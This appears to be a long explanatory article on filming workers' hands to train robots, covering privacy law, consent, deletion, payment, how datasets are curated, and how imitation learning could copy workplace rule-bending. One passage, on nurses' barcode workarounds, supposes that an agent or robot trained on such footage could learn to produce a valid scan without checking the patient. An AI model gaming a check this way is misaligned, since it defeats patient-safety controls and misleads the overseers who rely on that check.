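### Are a tailor's hands personal data?

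All of these duties apply only if the footage is personal data, which the Act defines as data about an individual who is "identifiable by or in relation to such data". Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, thinks most of the footage isn't. In *Indians training robots who may take over*, Narendran argues that blurring faces leaves only hands and motion, which the Act doesn't protect.

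This may be right about some of the finished video, but the factory and the collector would need a legal ground for filming even if they later made the video anonymous. The Act's definition of processing includes collecting and recording, and the factory has to film the tailor before it can blur anything. Someone with a list of wearers like the one at Pearl can also identify them however well the software blurs faces.

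Making the video anonymous is also harder than Narendran suggests. Economic Laws Practice's *Contours of Personal Data under the DPDP Act 2023* (2026) concludes that anonymised data probably falls outside the Act, but only if the process is irreversible and the company can't identify people by combining the result with other data it holds. In *An Egocentric Look at Video Photographer Identity* (2014), Hoshen and Peleg identified people wearing head cameras from how the camera moved during a few seconds of walking. They named the right person more than 90% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing.

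*EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models given a first-person clip could find another clip recorded by the same person. After training on footage labelled with who wore the camera, the best model's top choice was correct 81% of the time, compared with 0.6% by chance. Models without this training were correct less than 6% of the time, although the paper's abstract implies that they did far better. The background may explain part of the result, since trained models could also match clips by location up to 89% of the time. The background would help less in a factory where hundreds of people sit at identical machines.

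Hand movements alone may be enough to identify people in a small group. *Person Identification from Egocentric Human-Object Interactions using 3D Hand Pose* (Hamza, Hamid and Akram, 2025) used only the positions of 21 points on each hand, the same number that RoboCap's software records. Its system's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 97.5% across 12 people. Some clips overlapped in time, which would have made the test easier if parts of the same movement were in both the training and test data. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (2023) found that head and hand movements together, tracked by a headset and two controllers, were distinctive even among more than 50,000 people.

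All these systems need something to compare the footage with. An employer with other videos of its staff could probably match a blurred clip to a tailor. A developer in another country might be able to tell that two clips show the same person without learning who she is. The same file can therefore be personal data for the employer and arguably anonymous for the developer, at least until the developer obtains labelled footage of the same workers.

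### Consent and its alternatives in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires a legal ground for using personal data, and its regulators doubt that an employee can give valid consent to an employer. Under the principle reproduced in DPO Centre's *Recital 43*, consent shouldn't count where there is "a clear imbalance" between the person and the organisation. In its 2020 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers employees unlikely to respond freely when an employer asks to switch on workplace cameras, because they may fear the consequences of saying no.

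Workers can still give valid consent. The guidelines give the example of a film crew coming to an office. Staff who don't want to be in the background move to equivalent desks elsewhere and suffer no penalty, so the consent of those who stay is valid. A garment factory could similarly run two lines with the same pay and targets, and put cameras on only one. It would have to ensure that supervisors didn't press people to change lines.

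Greece's regulator fined the accountancy firm PwC 150,000 euros in 2019 after it told staff that it relied on their consent to process their data when it was relying on other legal grounds. Birketts' *Greek data protection authority fines PwC over unlawful processing of employee data* stresses that the guidance limits employers' use of consent without forbidding it.

Employers can also use data that they need to perform the employment contract, but a factory doesn't need to sell videos of a tailor to employ her. The factory could more realistically rely on its legitimate interests. It would have to identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the footage to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against those of the tailors. The need would be hard to show, because the factory could pay volunteers to sew in a studio instead. The weighing depends partly on what tailors would reasonably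 expect, and few would expect their employer to sell recordings of their hands. Workers can also object, and the factory must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

The GDPR also limits the reuse of recordings. Suppose the factory filmed the tailors to investigate accidents and later found a buyer who wanted the video to train sewing robots. Without consent or a specific law allowing the new use, the factory must assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. It must consider how closely the two are connected, its relationship with the tailors, how sensitive the footage is, how the new use could affect them and what safeguards exist. Investigating accidents has little to do with building sewing robots, so the factory would probably fail this test. It would do better to state the training purpose before filming.

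The factory would have to tell the tailors who will get the footage even if it blurred the video so that the buyer could never recognise them. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. But the court judged the duty to name recipients from the position of the organisation that collected the data, at the time of collection, and the factory knows who its tailors are.

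In Germany the factory would also need the agreement of its works council, a body elected by the staff, before introducing technical equipment that could monitor behaviour or performance. Courts look at what the equipment can do rather than what the employer intends, so a head camera would almost certainly qualify. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Through the council, the tailors could negotiate breaks from recording or a ban on efficiency reports, neither of which an individual is likely to get from a supervisor. But many smaller workplaces have no council.

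The EU's AI Act mostly regulates AI systems rather than the filming of people to train them. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, such as one that monitors performance. Using AI to rank tailors by idle time could trigger that duty, but selling video of their hands would not. Developers of high-risk systems trained on personal data must also track where the data came from and why it was originally collected. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but a November 2025 proposal from the European Commission would postpone them to as late as December 2027.

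### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the tailor's rights depend on her state. California's privacy law has fully covered employees of larger businesses since January 2023. The factory would have to tell her what it collects and whether it sells the data. She could ask to see or delete the footage, or tell the factory not to sell it, and the factory could not retaliate. The burden is on her to object, because the factory can usually film her and sell the footage until she does.

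The factory could escape most of these duties by making the footage "deidentified", but California's definition is fairly strict. It must not be reasonably possible to link the data to a particular person. The company must also publicly promise not to try to make that link, and must bind its buyers by contract to do the same. That would be difficult for anyone who publishes a dataset for all to download. Only California residents have these rights, so a tailor in Gurugram gets none of them when a Californian company trains a robot on her footage.

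Illinois has a stronger law on a narrower subject. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of "hand or face geometry". A company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. An employer may make signing that release a condition of the job, which European regulators would not regard as free consent. But the law also forbids companies to sell or otherwise profit from biometric identifiers, even with a signed release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

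It is unclear whether tracking a worker's hands counts as scanning hand geometry. The law excludes photographs, and a video of someone sewing isn't obviously a scan. But the software that prepares the video for robot training measures the position of every joint, which sounds much more like hand geometry. A developer would reply that it wants to copy the movement, not identify the worker. A federal appeals court accepted a related argument in 2024, holding that the law didn't cover face data that Meta couldn't use to identify anyone. The research on hand movements weakens that defence for a company that also has the workers' names.

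American labour law gives workers some collective rights. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain with a union before installing hidden cameras, and a union could make the same argument about head-mounted cameras. But only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union. Federal law also protects most non-union employees when they act together over working conditions, as Meta's staff did with their petition, but it doesn't require their employer to negotiate.

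China's Personal Information Protection Law lets employers use personal data without consent when they need it to manage staff under lawful workplace rules or a collective contract. Selling footage to a robot company goes beyond managing staff. If the employer relied on consent instead, it would need workers' separate consent to share the data with another company, and again to send it abroad. As in Europe, the law doesn't cover anonymised information. Narendran adds that important industrial data may leave China only after a security review. That rule protects the country's interests, and workers can't waive it or benefit from it directly.

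### Taking consent back

India's Act will let a worker withdraw consent as easily as she gave it. The company must then stop using her data and erase it, and make its contractors do the same, unless the law requires them to keep it. One of the Act's own rules requires companies to keep personal data for at least a year after they last process it, according to Chambers' *MeitY plans to cut short DPDP compliance timeline*. A tailor's footage may therefore stay in storage for another year after she withdraws consent, though the company couldn't go on selling it.

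Under Indian law, the seller has no clear duty to make an independent buyer delete its copy, because the buyer is not its contractor. The tailor can demand a list of the companies that received her data, then ask each one that Indian law covers to delete it. The GDPR and California's law help her more, because they require the seller to pass her deletion request on to buyers unless this would take disproportionate effort or be impossible, as it usually is with a public dataset.

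A trained policy is harder still to change. It consists of numbers that every clip in the training data has influenced slightly, so there is no separate file to delete. The reliable method is to remove the clip and retrain from scratch, at great expense. A developer can reduce that cost by dividing the data into groups and training a separate part of the system on each, so that a withdrawal requires retraining only that part. Other techniques adjust the finished model to behave as if it had never been trained on the clip, but their success is difficult to prove.

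Regulators can order a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face-recognition models built from its users' pictures. The European Data Protection Board advised in 2024 that national authorities could order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model if milder measures wouldn't work. It also accepted that some models contain no personal data because nobody could realistically extract any. This may well be true of a robot-control model that outputs only motor commands. It is less clear for a model that also predicts future video frames, because it might reproduce something from its training footage.

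Even completely deleting a worker's recordings would not remove the skill they helped teach the robot. If one of the roughly 14,200 people in Egocentric-100K withdrew and a developer retrained its policy without her seven hours of recordings, the robot would almost certainly sew just as well.

### Who owns a way of sewing?

Privacy law gives the tailor rights because someone might identify her, but the developer is paying for her skill, which is just as valuable without her name. A factory could therefore anonymise its video completely, satisfy most privacy laws, and still sell the recording of her skill. Pasi observes that the tailor's work now produces both a garment and a reusable dataset, and that privacy rights don't settle who should benefit from the dataset.

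Other branches of law don't help her much. Copyright in a film generally belongs to whoever arranged to make it, and it protects the recording rather than the technique it shows. A special way of guiding cloth might be a trade secret, but an employer would probably claim it. eWeek's *Singapore's Robot Boom Has a Worker Data Problem* (2026) notes that nobody has tested the question in Singapore, where the law already requires consent and limits the use of data to a stated purpose.

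It is not obvious that the tailor should own the technique. She probably learned much of it from colleagues, who learned it from others, and people have always been free to watch a skilled worker and copy what she does. Recording her is different because one recording can train any number of machines, and it can't be made without her cooperation. This seems a better reason to pay her for recording than to give her control over every robot that can sew a seam.

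### Royalties, bargaining and data trusts

The simplest way to pay workers more is to give them a share of each sale. At Chinese prices, a 10% royalty would be 10 to 30 yuan per hour of footage, at least as much as Zhang's factory pays her. She would receive it again whenever the seller found another buyer. Sales contracts already record the price and the number of hours, so the royalty would be fairly easy to administer. The main resistance comes from factory owners worried about their margins, who have opposed direct payments to workers, according to eWeek.

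A royalty on the robots would be much harder to calculate. Suppose a developer trained a robot on Egocentric-100K and set aside a million dollars for the people in it. If the money were divided by hours recorded, the average share would be about $70 per person. But hours are a poor measure of each person's contribution, since a policy may learn more from an unusual repair than from a week of identical seams. Neither kind of royalty would help a tailor who never wore a camera and lost her job to the robot.

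A union could negotiate a collective agreement that sets the purpose of the recording, bans its use for discipline, and gives workers a right to refuse and a share of the income. In 2025, after almost a year on strike, American video-game performers, including motion-capture actors, won a contract that requires consent and disclosure when a company makes a digital replica of them. That contract protects performers whom someone could recognise. Factory workers would need different terms, because a sewing robot does not replicate any particular tailor. They also have less bargaining power, because a data collector who dislikes the terms in one factory can go to another.

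A data trust is meant to solve this by holding footage from many workplaces and licensing it on the workers' behalf. Narendran proposes a national exchange that would register training data from India. Contributors would be its beneficiaries, and some of the revenue would pay for training in new skills. China already has state-backed exchanges that price and trade industrial data under enforceable restrictions. Narendran warns that simply keeping data inside India would drive collectors to Kenya, Ethiopia or Bangladesh. An expensive or slow exchange could have the same effect. Workers might also see little of the money if it went into general training schemes.

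On 31 October 2026, India's government launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *MeitY launches handbook for controlled AI training* (2026) reports that the framework combines controlled computing, records of where the data came from, and contracts that limit what a developer may do with it. With controlled computing, a developer could train on footage without taking a copy away, which would make it easier to honour a worker's later withdrawal of consent. But such a system enforces whatever permissions the contributing organisation agrees to. If the factory contributes the data, the tailors will need a union or a trustee to give them a say in the terms.

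## Who decides what the robot learns?

A union contract or a data trust could give tailors a say in who uses their footage without giving them a say in what a robot learns from it. A tailor controls, at most, the movements of her own hands. Other people choose which jobs to record, which minutes to keep and how much each clip counts in training.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Who is usually absent |
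|---|---|---|
| Which tasks to record | The buyer or the collector | People who do the job |
| Which workplace to film, and how fast people work there | The collector and the employer | The wearer and the buyer |
| How to do the task | The wearer, sometimes under instructions | The buyer, unless the job is scripted |
| Which clips to keep | The collector's software and staff | The wearer |
| How to describe each clip | Annotators or an AI model | The wearer |
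| How much each clip counts, and what to reward later | The developer | The wearer and the employer |

### The buyer and the employer

Buyers often start by ordering particular tasks. Ravi Shankar of Objectways told AFP, in an article Dawn published, that clients ask for videos of people folding clothes, making coffee and making sandwiches. In November 2025, the Los Angeles Times described a 20-year-old in Bengaluru who gave up his business recording movements for AI training because clients specified everything down to the colour of the table. A cook has no part in such an order, though she might have told the client that a robot is needed more for cleaning the slicer than for making the sandwich.

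The employer has more influence over footage from ordinary shifts. The businesses that took part in RoboCap-10k had already bought their tools, trained their staff and set their targets, so the footage can include hurried movements and skipped steps caused by a tight quota. The released data never identifies the site or the employer, according to Hughes and colleagues, so a developer could not select footage only from factories with good safety records.

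### HubEgo-100K's nine stages

Hub Labs asks each contributor to HubEgo-100K to record a named task but doesn't script how they do it. Amirian and colleagues describe nine stages between the contributor's phone and the released dataset.

| Stage | What happens to the footage |
|---|---|
| 1. Capture | The phone records video and its own movements |
| 2. Head-mount check | Software removes footage if the phone wasn't on the person's head |
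| 3. Segmentation | An AI model keeps only the parts where the hands are doing the named task |
| 4. Hand visibility | Two AI models check one frame a second; software cuts long stretches without hands and drops recordings that show too little of them |
| 5. Privacy | AI models find children, other people's faces and private text, and software cuts them out |
| 6. Episode assembly | Each remaining part becomes a separate clip of up to 30 minutes |
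| 7. Timing | Software checks for gaps and lines up the video with the motion readings |
| 8. Task balance | Hub Labs adjusts the hours so that none of the 56 types of task dominates |
| 9. Labelling | An AI model describes each clip and rates its difficulty, and software packages the data |

Suppose an electrician records herself replacing a wall socket. She switches off the power at a fuse box in another room, comes back, tests the socket with a meter and only then touches the wires. The segmentation model might classify the walk to the fuse box as not part of replacing a socket. The software might also cut the walk if her hands are out of view. The clip could then begin with her testing the socket, or even reaching into it, and a policy trained on it would have no information that the power was off.

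An electrician who left the power on could produce almost the same clip, and she might lose less footage because she never left the room to turn it off.

Some checks do survive. In one released clip, a watchmaker tests a watch movement with meter probes, and the label mentions it. But measuring or inspecting is the main action in only 137 of the 10,124 hours. (The model assigns one main action to each clip, so this leaves out shorter checks made during other work.)

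Amirian and colleagues don't describe any step that checks whether the contributor did the job correctly or safely. Their figure of 96.9% of time on task is a model's estimate of how often contributors' hands were doing the named task, so someone wiring a socket badly would still count as on task. Human reviewers can overrule the automatic decisions, but the paper doesn't report how many clips they reviewed. According to the datasheet, nobody audited the machine-written labels.

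Another electrician could probably spot the missing step in seconds, but Hub Labs doesn't report consulting one or the contributor. Outsiders would also have difficulty finding out what the company cut, because it has released neither its curation software nor the footage it removed.

People do more of the curation for RoboCap-10k. Trained annotators divide the recordings into clips, a second person reviews every division, and any that fail go back for correction. The written guidelines cover where a task begins and ends and which footage is unusable. Hughes and colleagues don't mention any guidance on recognising bad or dangerous work.

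### Whose work is in the data?

A dataset with thousands of contributors might still consist mostly of a few people's work. Amirian and colleagues therefore calculate an effective number of contributors, using the exponential of entropy:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is one person's share of the total hours, and the sum runs over everyone in the dataset. Suppose four people record ten hours in total. If each records two and a half hours, N is 4. If one records seven hours and the others one hour each, N falls to about 2.6, which means the data is about as concentrated as if 2.6 people had recorded equal amounts.

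HubEgo-100K has 12,227 contributors and an effective number of 5,666, meaning that its hours are spread about as evenly as if 5,666 people had each recorded for 1.8 hours. This is good evidence that no small group dominates, and no one supplied more than 0.22% of the hours. But the effective number measures only how the hours are divided among contributors. It would be the same if they all worked in one city and had learned their trade from the same teacher. The release contains no information on location, age or gender, so a developer can't tell whose habits are common in it.

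Hughes and colleagues report that most of their footage comes from India and the Philippines. The rest comes from Nigeria, Colombia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Mexico, Chile, Malaysia, Indonesia and Spain, and six of these nine countries each supply less than 1% of the hours. A robot trained on this footage could be used in a country where workers use different tools and follow different safety rules.

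The trades are also unevenly represented. Machine sewing accounts for 14.9% of RoboCap-10k's hours and farming for 10.7%, compared with 2.8% for vehicle repair, 1.8% for electronics and 1.3% for building construction. Digital and workplace tasks account for 3.4%. The largest group of clips in that category shows people using smartphones, some of whom may have been working and others reading personal messages.

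HubEgo-100K is almost the same size as RoboCap-10k, but it has about 1,300 hours from construction and renovation sites, while RoboCap-10k has about 130 hours of building work. A developer's choice between them therefore affects how much footage of a dangerous trade its robot trains on.

Both datasets favour people who work with two hands. RoboCap-10k includes only clips in which software can track both hands, and Hub Labs drops recordings that show both hands too rarely. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that one-handed work is underrepresented. A skilled worker who can use only one hand would hardly appear in either dataset, although many robots have only one arm and might learn most from that person.

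### Folding towels to order

A worker wearing a camera on an ordinary shift at least decides how to do the task, but staged recording removes much of that freedom. The Los Angeles Times describes the rules that Naveen Kumar, an engineering graduate at Objectways, followed when folding hand towels for the camera. He had to pick up each towel from a basket on his right using only his right hand, shake it out with both hands, fold it three times and put it in the left corner of the desk. If he took more than a minute or missed a step, he had to start again.

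The company sent 200 of these videos to a client in the United States. Kumar said his team sometimes had to delete close to 150 or 200 videos because of "silly errors" in folding or placement. A towel folded differently might be just as neat, but the video would still be useless to this client. A left-handed person would have to learn to fold like a right-handed person.

Software can also enforce a style. The app that Nagireddy Sriramyachandra uses to film her housework for Objectways blares "hands not detected" when she isn't recording properly. In China, 易 found that Mifeng's platform, which pays only for approved footage, may reject clips with a blocked lens, an unfinished task or non-standard movements. People paid this way have a strong reason to move as the reviewer expects, even if they know a better way to do the job.

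Clients want variety, but mostly in the surroundings. At Objectways' studio, staff change the wallpaper after several thousand hours of filming. Rani N., who folds towels there, moves to a new spot on the bed but keeps doing the same task.

Strict scripts could make robots safer. If a client required every demonstrator to switch off a machine before clearing a jam, the collector would delete any video without that step, just as Objectways deletes videos in which a towel is badly placed. But the client would have to know that the step matters and be willing to pay for the extra seconds. A one-minute limit encourages people to leave such steps out.

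### Why developers like uniform demonstrators

Two people reaching for a cup behind a bottle may take different paths, one around the left side and the other around the right. Both paths work, but a simple policy trained on both may learn their average and knock over the bottle. The policy also copies the missed grasps and unsteady movements of less skilled people.

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, using demonstrations from people who controlled simulated robots remotely. One dataset contained 200 demonstrations of each task from a single experienced operator. Another contained 300 per task from six people, two of them experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. The researchers trained policies with plain behaviour cloning, which uses only the current observation, and with a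 version that also uses earlier observations.

| Task | Plain cloning, one skilled operator | Plain cloning, six operators | With memory, one skilled operator | With memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a can in a bin | 95.3% | 86.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Placing a square nut on a rod | 78.7% | 52.7% | 84.0% | 78.0% |

With plain cloning, the policy trained on the skilled operator's smaller dataset did 26 percentage points better on the nut task. Adding memory reduced the difference to six points. The cube task was so easy that it made no difference who demonstrated it.

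This comparison changes both the number of people and their average skill, so it can't show which was responsible. The team's tests on smaller groups help. On the nut task, plain cloning succeeded 58.7% of the time with 100 demonstrations from the group's two experienced members, better than with all 300. Adding 100 from the two inexperienced members reduced that rate to 46.7%, but it raised the success rate of the policy with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. A developer who throws out beginners' work may therefore be compensating for a weakness in the model, and a better model might learn something from that work.

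Developers can also keep part of a person's style and remove the rest. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations from people operating AgiBot robots to train a policy that predicts a fixed number of steps at a time. Suppose two operators move a slice of bread along the same path, one twice as fast as the other. In the same number of steps, the fast operator reaches the plate and the slow one gets halfway, so the training data contains two different correct answers for the same starting picture.

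The team trained a second model to estimate the typical speed for whatever the cameras showed. They slowed down or sped up each demonstration towards that speed but kept its path, because they regard different paths as useful alternative strategies. The average score on four tasks, including pouring water and making a sandwich, rose from 0.46 to 0.53. Using two and a half times as much pretraining data gave about the same improvement.

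The method should preserve a slowdown that most operators share, such as a pause to line up a plug. But if one operator slows down near a hot pan and her colleagues don't, the method would remove much of her slowdown. Shi and colleagues describe differences in speed as noise. That is reasonable if the goal is to finish making a sandwich, but some of those differences could come from one person being more careful than another.

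Differences between people can also be useful. In *EgoVerse*, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) found that people given identical instructions differed consistently in their timing, the paths of their hands and how they coordinated both hands. The researchers recorded people folding clothes in one room and trained models on demonstrations from 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of them, always using two hours of footage in total. Models trained on more people were better at predicting the movements of someone new.

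No robot folded anything in that test, so its result doesn't contradict the one for the nut. A robot with one fixed job has little need to predict how an unfamiliar person would do it, so a single skilled demonstrator may well be the best choice, although the developer would then have only one person's habits to learn from.

### How much influence do workers have?

Companies and governments clearly think robots need to learn from skilled workers rather than from just anyone. *This South Korean hotel worker is training a robot* (Kim, 2026) describes David Park, who has worked at the Lotte Hotel Seoul for nine years. About once a month, he folds napkins and wipes glasses while wearing cameras on his head, chest and hands. South Korea's government has also announced a $33 million project to record the "instinctive know-how" of master technicians.

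The robot learns Park's technique through other people. RLWRLD, the start-up that records him, first converts the footage into data. Its engineers then repeat the tasks while wearing virtual-reality headsets and motion-tracking gloves, which capture joint angles and force. If an engineer finds one of Park's folds awkward and simplifies it, the robot may learn the simpler fold.

The robot's body also limits what workers can teach it. When Punamiya and colleagues added human recordings to the training for packing a grocery bag, two of their three robots improved and one got worse. They suspect that this robot's build had forced its operators to pack differently from the people in the videos. If so, the engineers who designed its arms had in effect ruled out some human techniques before anyone recorded them.

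The developer's settings affect every wearer's recordings at once. Li and colleagues gave human recordings a weight of 0.1 in their training formula, and raising it to 1 would make them all count ten times as much. By comparison, the most active contributor to HubEgo-100K supplied about 0.2% of its hours. A developer can also reward or block particular behaviour later, whatever the recordings show.

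An individual worker therefore supplies movements while others set the standards. Workers as a group have more influence, though they don't choose how to use it. If nearly everyone on a sewing line guides the cloth in the same way, a policy will probably learn to do the same, even if no curator thinks about it. It will probably learn shared bad habits too. If only one machinist skips a guard check, her clips may have little effect, but if the whole line skips it, the recordings make skipping look normal.

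Kim Seok, policy director at the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, wants employers and the government to engage with workers over AI. He is mainly concerned about jobs and the loss of a path into skilled work, but such talks could also cover how training clips are chosen. Experienced tailors could help write the guidelines and mark clips where someone left out a check. Without a firm promise that managers won't use those marks to discipline anyone, the tailors would have good reason to protect their colleagues by marking nothing.

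## Why do workers bend rules, and would imitation copy it?

If a developer asked experienced tailors to mark every clip in which someone departed from the written procedure, they would probably mark many. Studies of hospitals, factories and chemical plants have found that workers often depart from procedures, usually to get the job done and usually without harm. But some departures are dangerous, and behaviour cloning cannot distinguish these from the harmless ones. In its simplest form, it copies each departure about as often as it appears in the training data.

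### Written procedures and actual work

Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined by the people who write procedures from work as done by the people who are supposed to follow them. *Where the rubber meets the road* (Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel, 2015) points out that the gap between the two can make a medical guideline difficult or impossible to follow. Managers often try to close the gap, but *Implementing resilience engineering for healthcare quality improvement using the CARE model* argues that some of it will always remain, because people keep adapting their work to local conditions.

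The psychologist James Reason became interested in rule-bending after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in 1986. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, he separates errors from violations. An error is unintended, as when the Chernobyl operators let the reactor's power fall lower than they had planned. A violation is a deliberate departure from a safety procedure, though rarely meant to cause harm, as when the operators shut down one safety system after another to finish an electrical test.

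This distinction matters for training data because errors are easier to find than violations. An annotator who doesn't know any of the rules can still recognize a dropped part or a crooked seam as a failure and remove the clip, but a violation often looks like quick, competent work.

Reason describes several kinds of violation. In routine violations, people take the easiest path, like walkers who wear a muddy track across a park lawn between a bus stop and a station. Others break rules for excitement, such as sailors who relieve a dull voyage by passing too close to another ship. Sometimes people can't do the job without breaking the rules.

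His example of the last kind comes from British Rail, whose shunters coupled wagons. The rules required them to wait until an engine had finished pushing the wagons together before stepping between them. But some shackles were too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only as the wagons met. The only immediate way to couple these wagons was to stand between them while they were moving, and every year some shunters died trapped between the buffers. A robot trained on recordings of this work would learn to stand in the same dangerous place, while one that strictly followed the rules would leave these wagons uncoupled.

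Companies create such conflicts partly because they tend to respond to each accident by prohibiting whatever contributed to it. The rules therefore permit fewer actions over time, even though finishing the job may require as many as before. Reason adds that people who first break a rule out of necessity often find the new way easier and make it a habit.

Reason cites a survey of 4,000 people at a petrochemical plant in north-west England. About 80% reported using the written procedures for jobs critical to safety or quality, but only 30% for solving problems and 10% for maintenance. Among operators, 56% used "black books", private notes on how to do a job that workers pass on to new colleagues, as did 51% of managers. Workers said that the job wouldn't get done if they followed the official procedures to the letter, or that they trusted their own experience more. Footage of an ordinary shift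 at this plant would often show workers following the black books instead of the official procedures.

According to Reason, the people most likely to break rules are young men who think highly of their own skills. They may be fairly experienced and no more prone to errors than anyone else. A developer who selects fast, fluent demonstrators could therefore record more rule-bending than one who selects people at random.

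### Nurses and barcode scanners

Hospitals provide one of the best measurements of rule-bending. In many, a nurse has to scan the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving a dose. A computer raises an alert if either doesn't match the prescription. The procedure is short, so an observer can easily tell when a nurse departs from it.

van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, analysed 5,793 occasions on which 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals gave medicine. The nurses used at least one workaround on 62.7% of them. The most common type was a departure from the basic procedure, such as not scanning at all. Nurses also scanned medicines for several patients at once or ignored alerts.

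Some of these nurses had little choice, because a patient without a wristband has no barcode to scan. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* cites an earlier study by Koppel and colleagues that found 15 types of workaround and 31 causes. In one type, staff stuck copies of patients' barcodes to a computer cart so they could scan the cart instead of the patient. A computer log might then show a normal scan even though nobody had checked the wristband. An agent or robot trained on this work could learn to produce the scan without identifying the patient.

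Workload had the strongest association with workarounds. On wards with at least six patients per nurse, the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high as on wards with five or fewer. (Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, so workarounds were not 5.6 times as common.) The odds were also 3.6 times as high on evening rounds as on early morning ones. A nurse's experience made no significant difference. The study can't prove that heavy workloads caused the workarounds, but it suggests that footage a developer buys from an understaffed workplace will contain more workarounds.

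The same team had earlier found that medication errors were associated with workarounds. But following every procedure can also cause problems. *When procedures meet practice in community pharmacies* describes an operating department where a safety protocol interfered with surgery. If every departure from procedure were removed from the training data, a robot could therefore stop working whenever the procedure doesn't fit the situation.

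### How a departure becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people stop seeing a departure from a standard as a problem. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in its booster rockets had failed in the cold. Engineers had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), but managers overruled them and the shuttle launched at 36°F (2°C).

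Vaughan found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making process, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She had expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. Engineers had seen damage to the seals after earlier flights and tried to fix it, but because the shuttle kept returning safely, they came to see the damage as a tolerable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, which an article from the University of Chicago Press describes as people gradually reclassifying "not okay" as "okay".

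Something similar may have happened on the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were shut unless someone told him otherwise. Reason thinks the crew had probably broken the same rules before without consequences. A recording from the bridge on an earlier voyage would have shown a captain leaving port without checking the doors, and nothing going wrong.

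Training data has the same weakness, because most clips of a skipped check end well. Suppose that skipping a particular check causes an injury once in 10,000 times. A dataset with 300 clips of people skipping it would have a 97% chance of containing no injuries. But if 1,000 robots each skipped the check three times a day, at the same risk, they would cause an injury about every three days.

Normalisation also makes it harder to find rule-bending by asking workers. A mechanic who knows she is taking a risk could point it out to an annotator, but if everyone in her workshop has done the job that way for years, she may not think there is anything to report.

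### Does being watched make people more careful?

People may follow the rules more closely while they are wearing a camera. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a huge mobile-phone factory in southern China where managers could see clearly across the production floor. Three Chinese students took jobs on the assembly lines without telling their colleagues they were researchers. Their colleagues taught them "a ton of little tricks" for working faster or more safely, and told them to stop using the tricks whenever a manager or customer came near.

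For example, the rules required gloves or rubber fingertip covers on both hands. Many workers wore only one glove or cut off the fingertips, because bare fingers were quicker with small parts. When a customer visited, word went down the line and everyone put on a full pair. Workers also hid extra helpers and wrote the target number on output boards. If a camera had made workers as cautious as a customer's visit did, it would have recorded the official method, which was often slower.

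Bernstein then hung curtains around two of the 16 lines for five months. Average output there rose from 216 to 240 working devices an hour, while output on the other lines stayed at about 218. Most of the tricks were evidently good for production, since the count excluded defective devices, but it did not measure injuries. The experiment involved only two lines, but it is good evidence that hidden rule-bending can be useful and that workers may know more about a job than the people who designed it.

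In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018) compared how often staff at a Taiwanese hospital cleaned their hands in front of open observers and in front of medical students who were secretly keeping count. Across 3,047 matched pairs of observations, staff cleaned their hands on 78% of the occasions when they should have in front of the open observers, and on 55% in front of the students.

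Nurses changed their behaviour much more than doctors did. Nurses complied 84% of the time when observed openly and 54% when observed secretly, while doctors complied 68% and 57% of the time. Someone using only the open observations would have concluded that nurses were much more careful than doctors. A developer comparing head-camera footage from two factories could make the same mistake if workers in one were more worried about who would see it.

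A device may affect workers' behavior less than a person standing nearby does. In a Brazilian intensive care unit, sensors counted hand-washing around the clock. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that the sensors recorded 71% compliance when human observers were present and 40% when no observers were there.

Devices that track individuals can have a large effect on compliance, at least for a while. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues studied radio tags that recorded whether each staff member had washed their hands. Compliance rose considerably at first, then gradually declined. It fell below its original level in units that stopped using the system. The decline began after about two years, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching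 about compliance*. Dai suspects that fear of punishment had replaced people's own reasons for washing their hands, so neither was left when the monitoring ended, but the team had no data to test this.

Few wearers of head cameras have been recorded for close to two years. The average worker in Egocentric-100K supplied about seven hours of footage, or roughly one shift. That may be too little time for workers to stop taking extra care, although they might forget about a camera sooner than about a system that scores them. Nobody has compared the same workers with and without a head camera, so the size of the effect is unknown.

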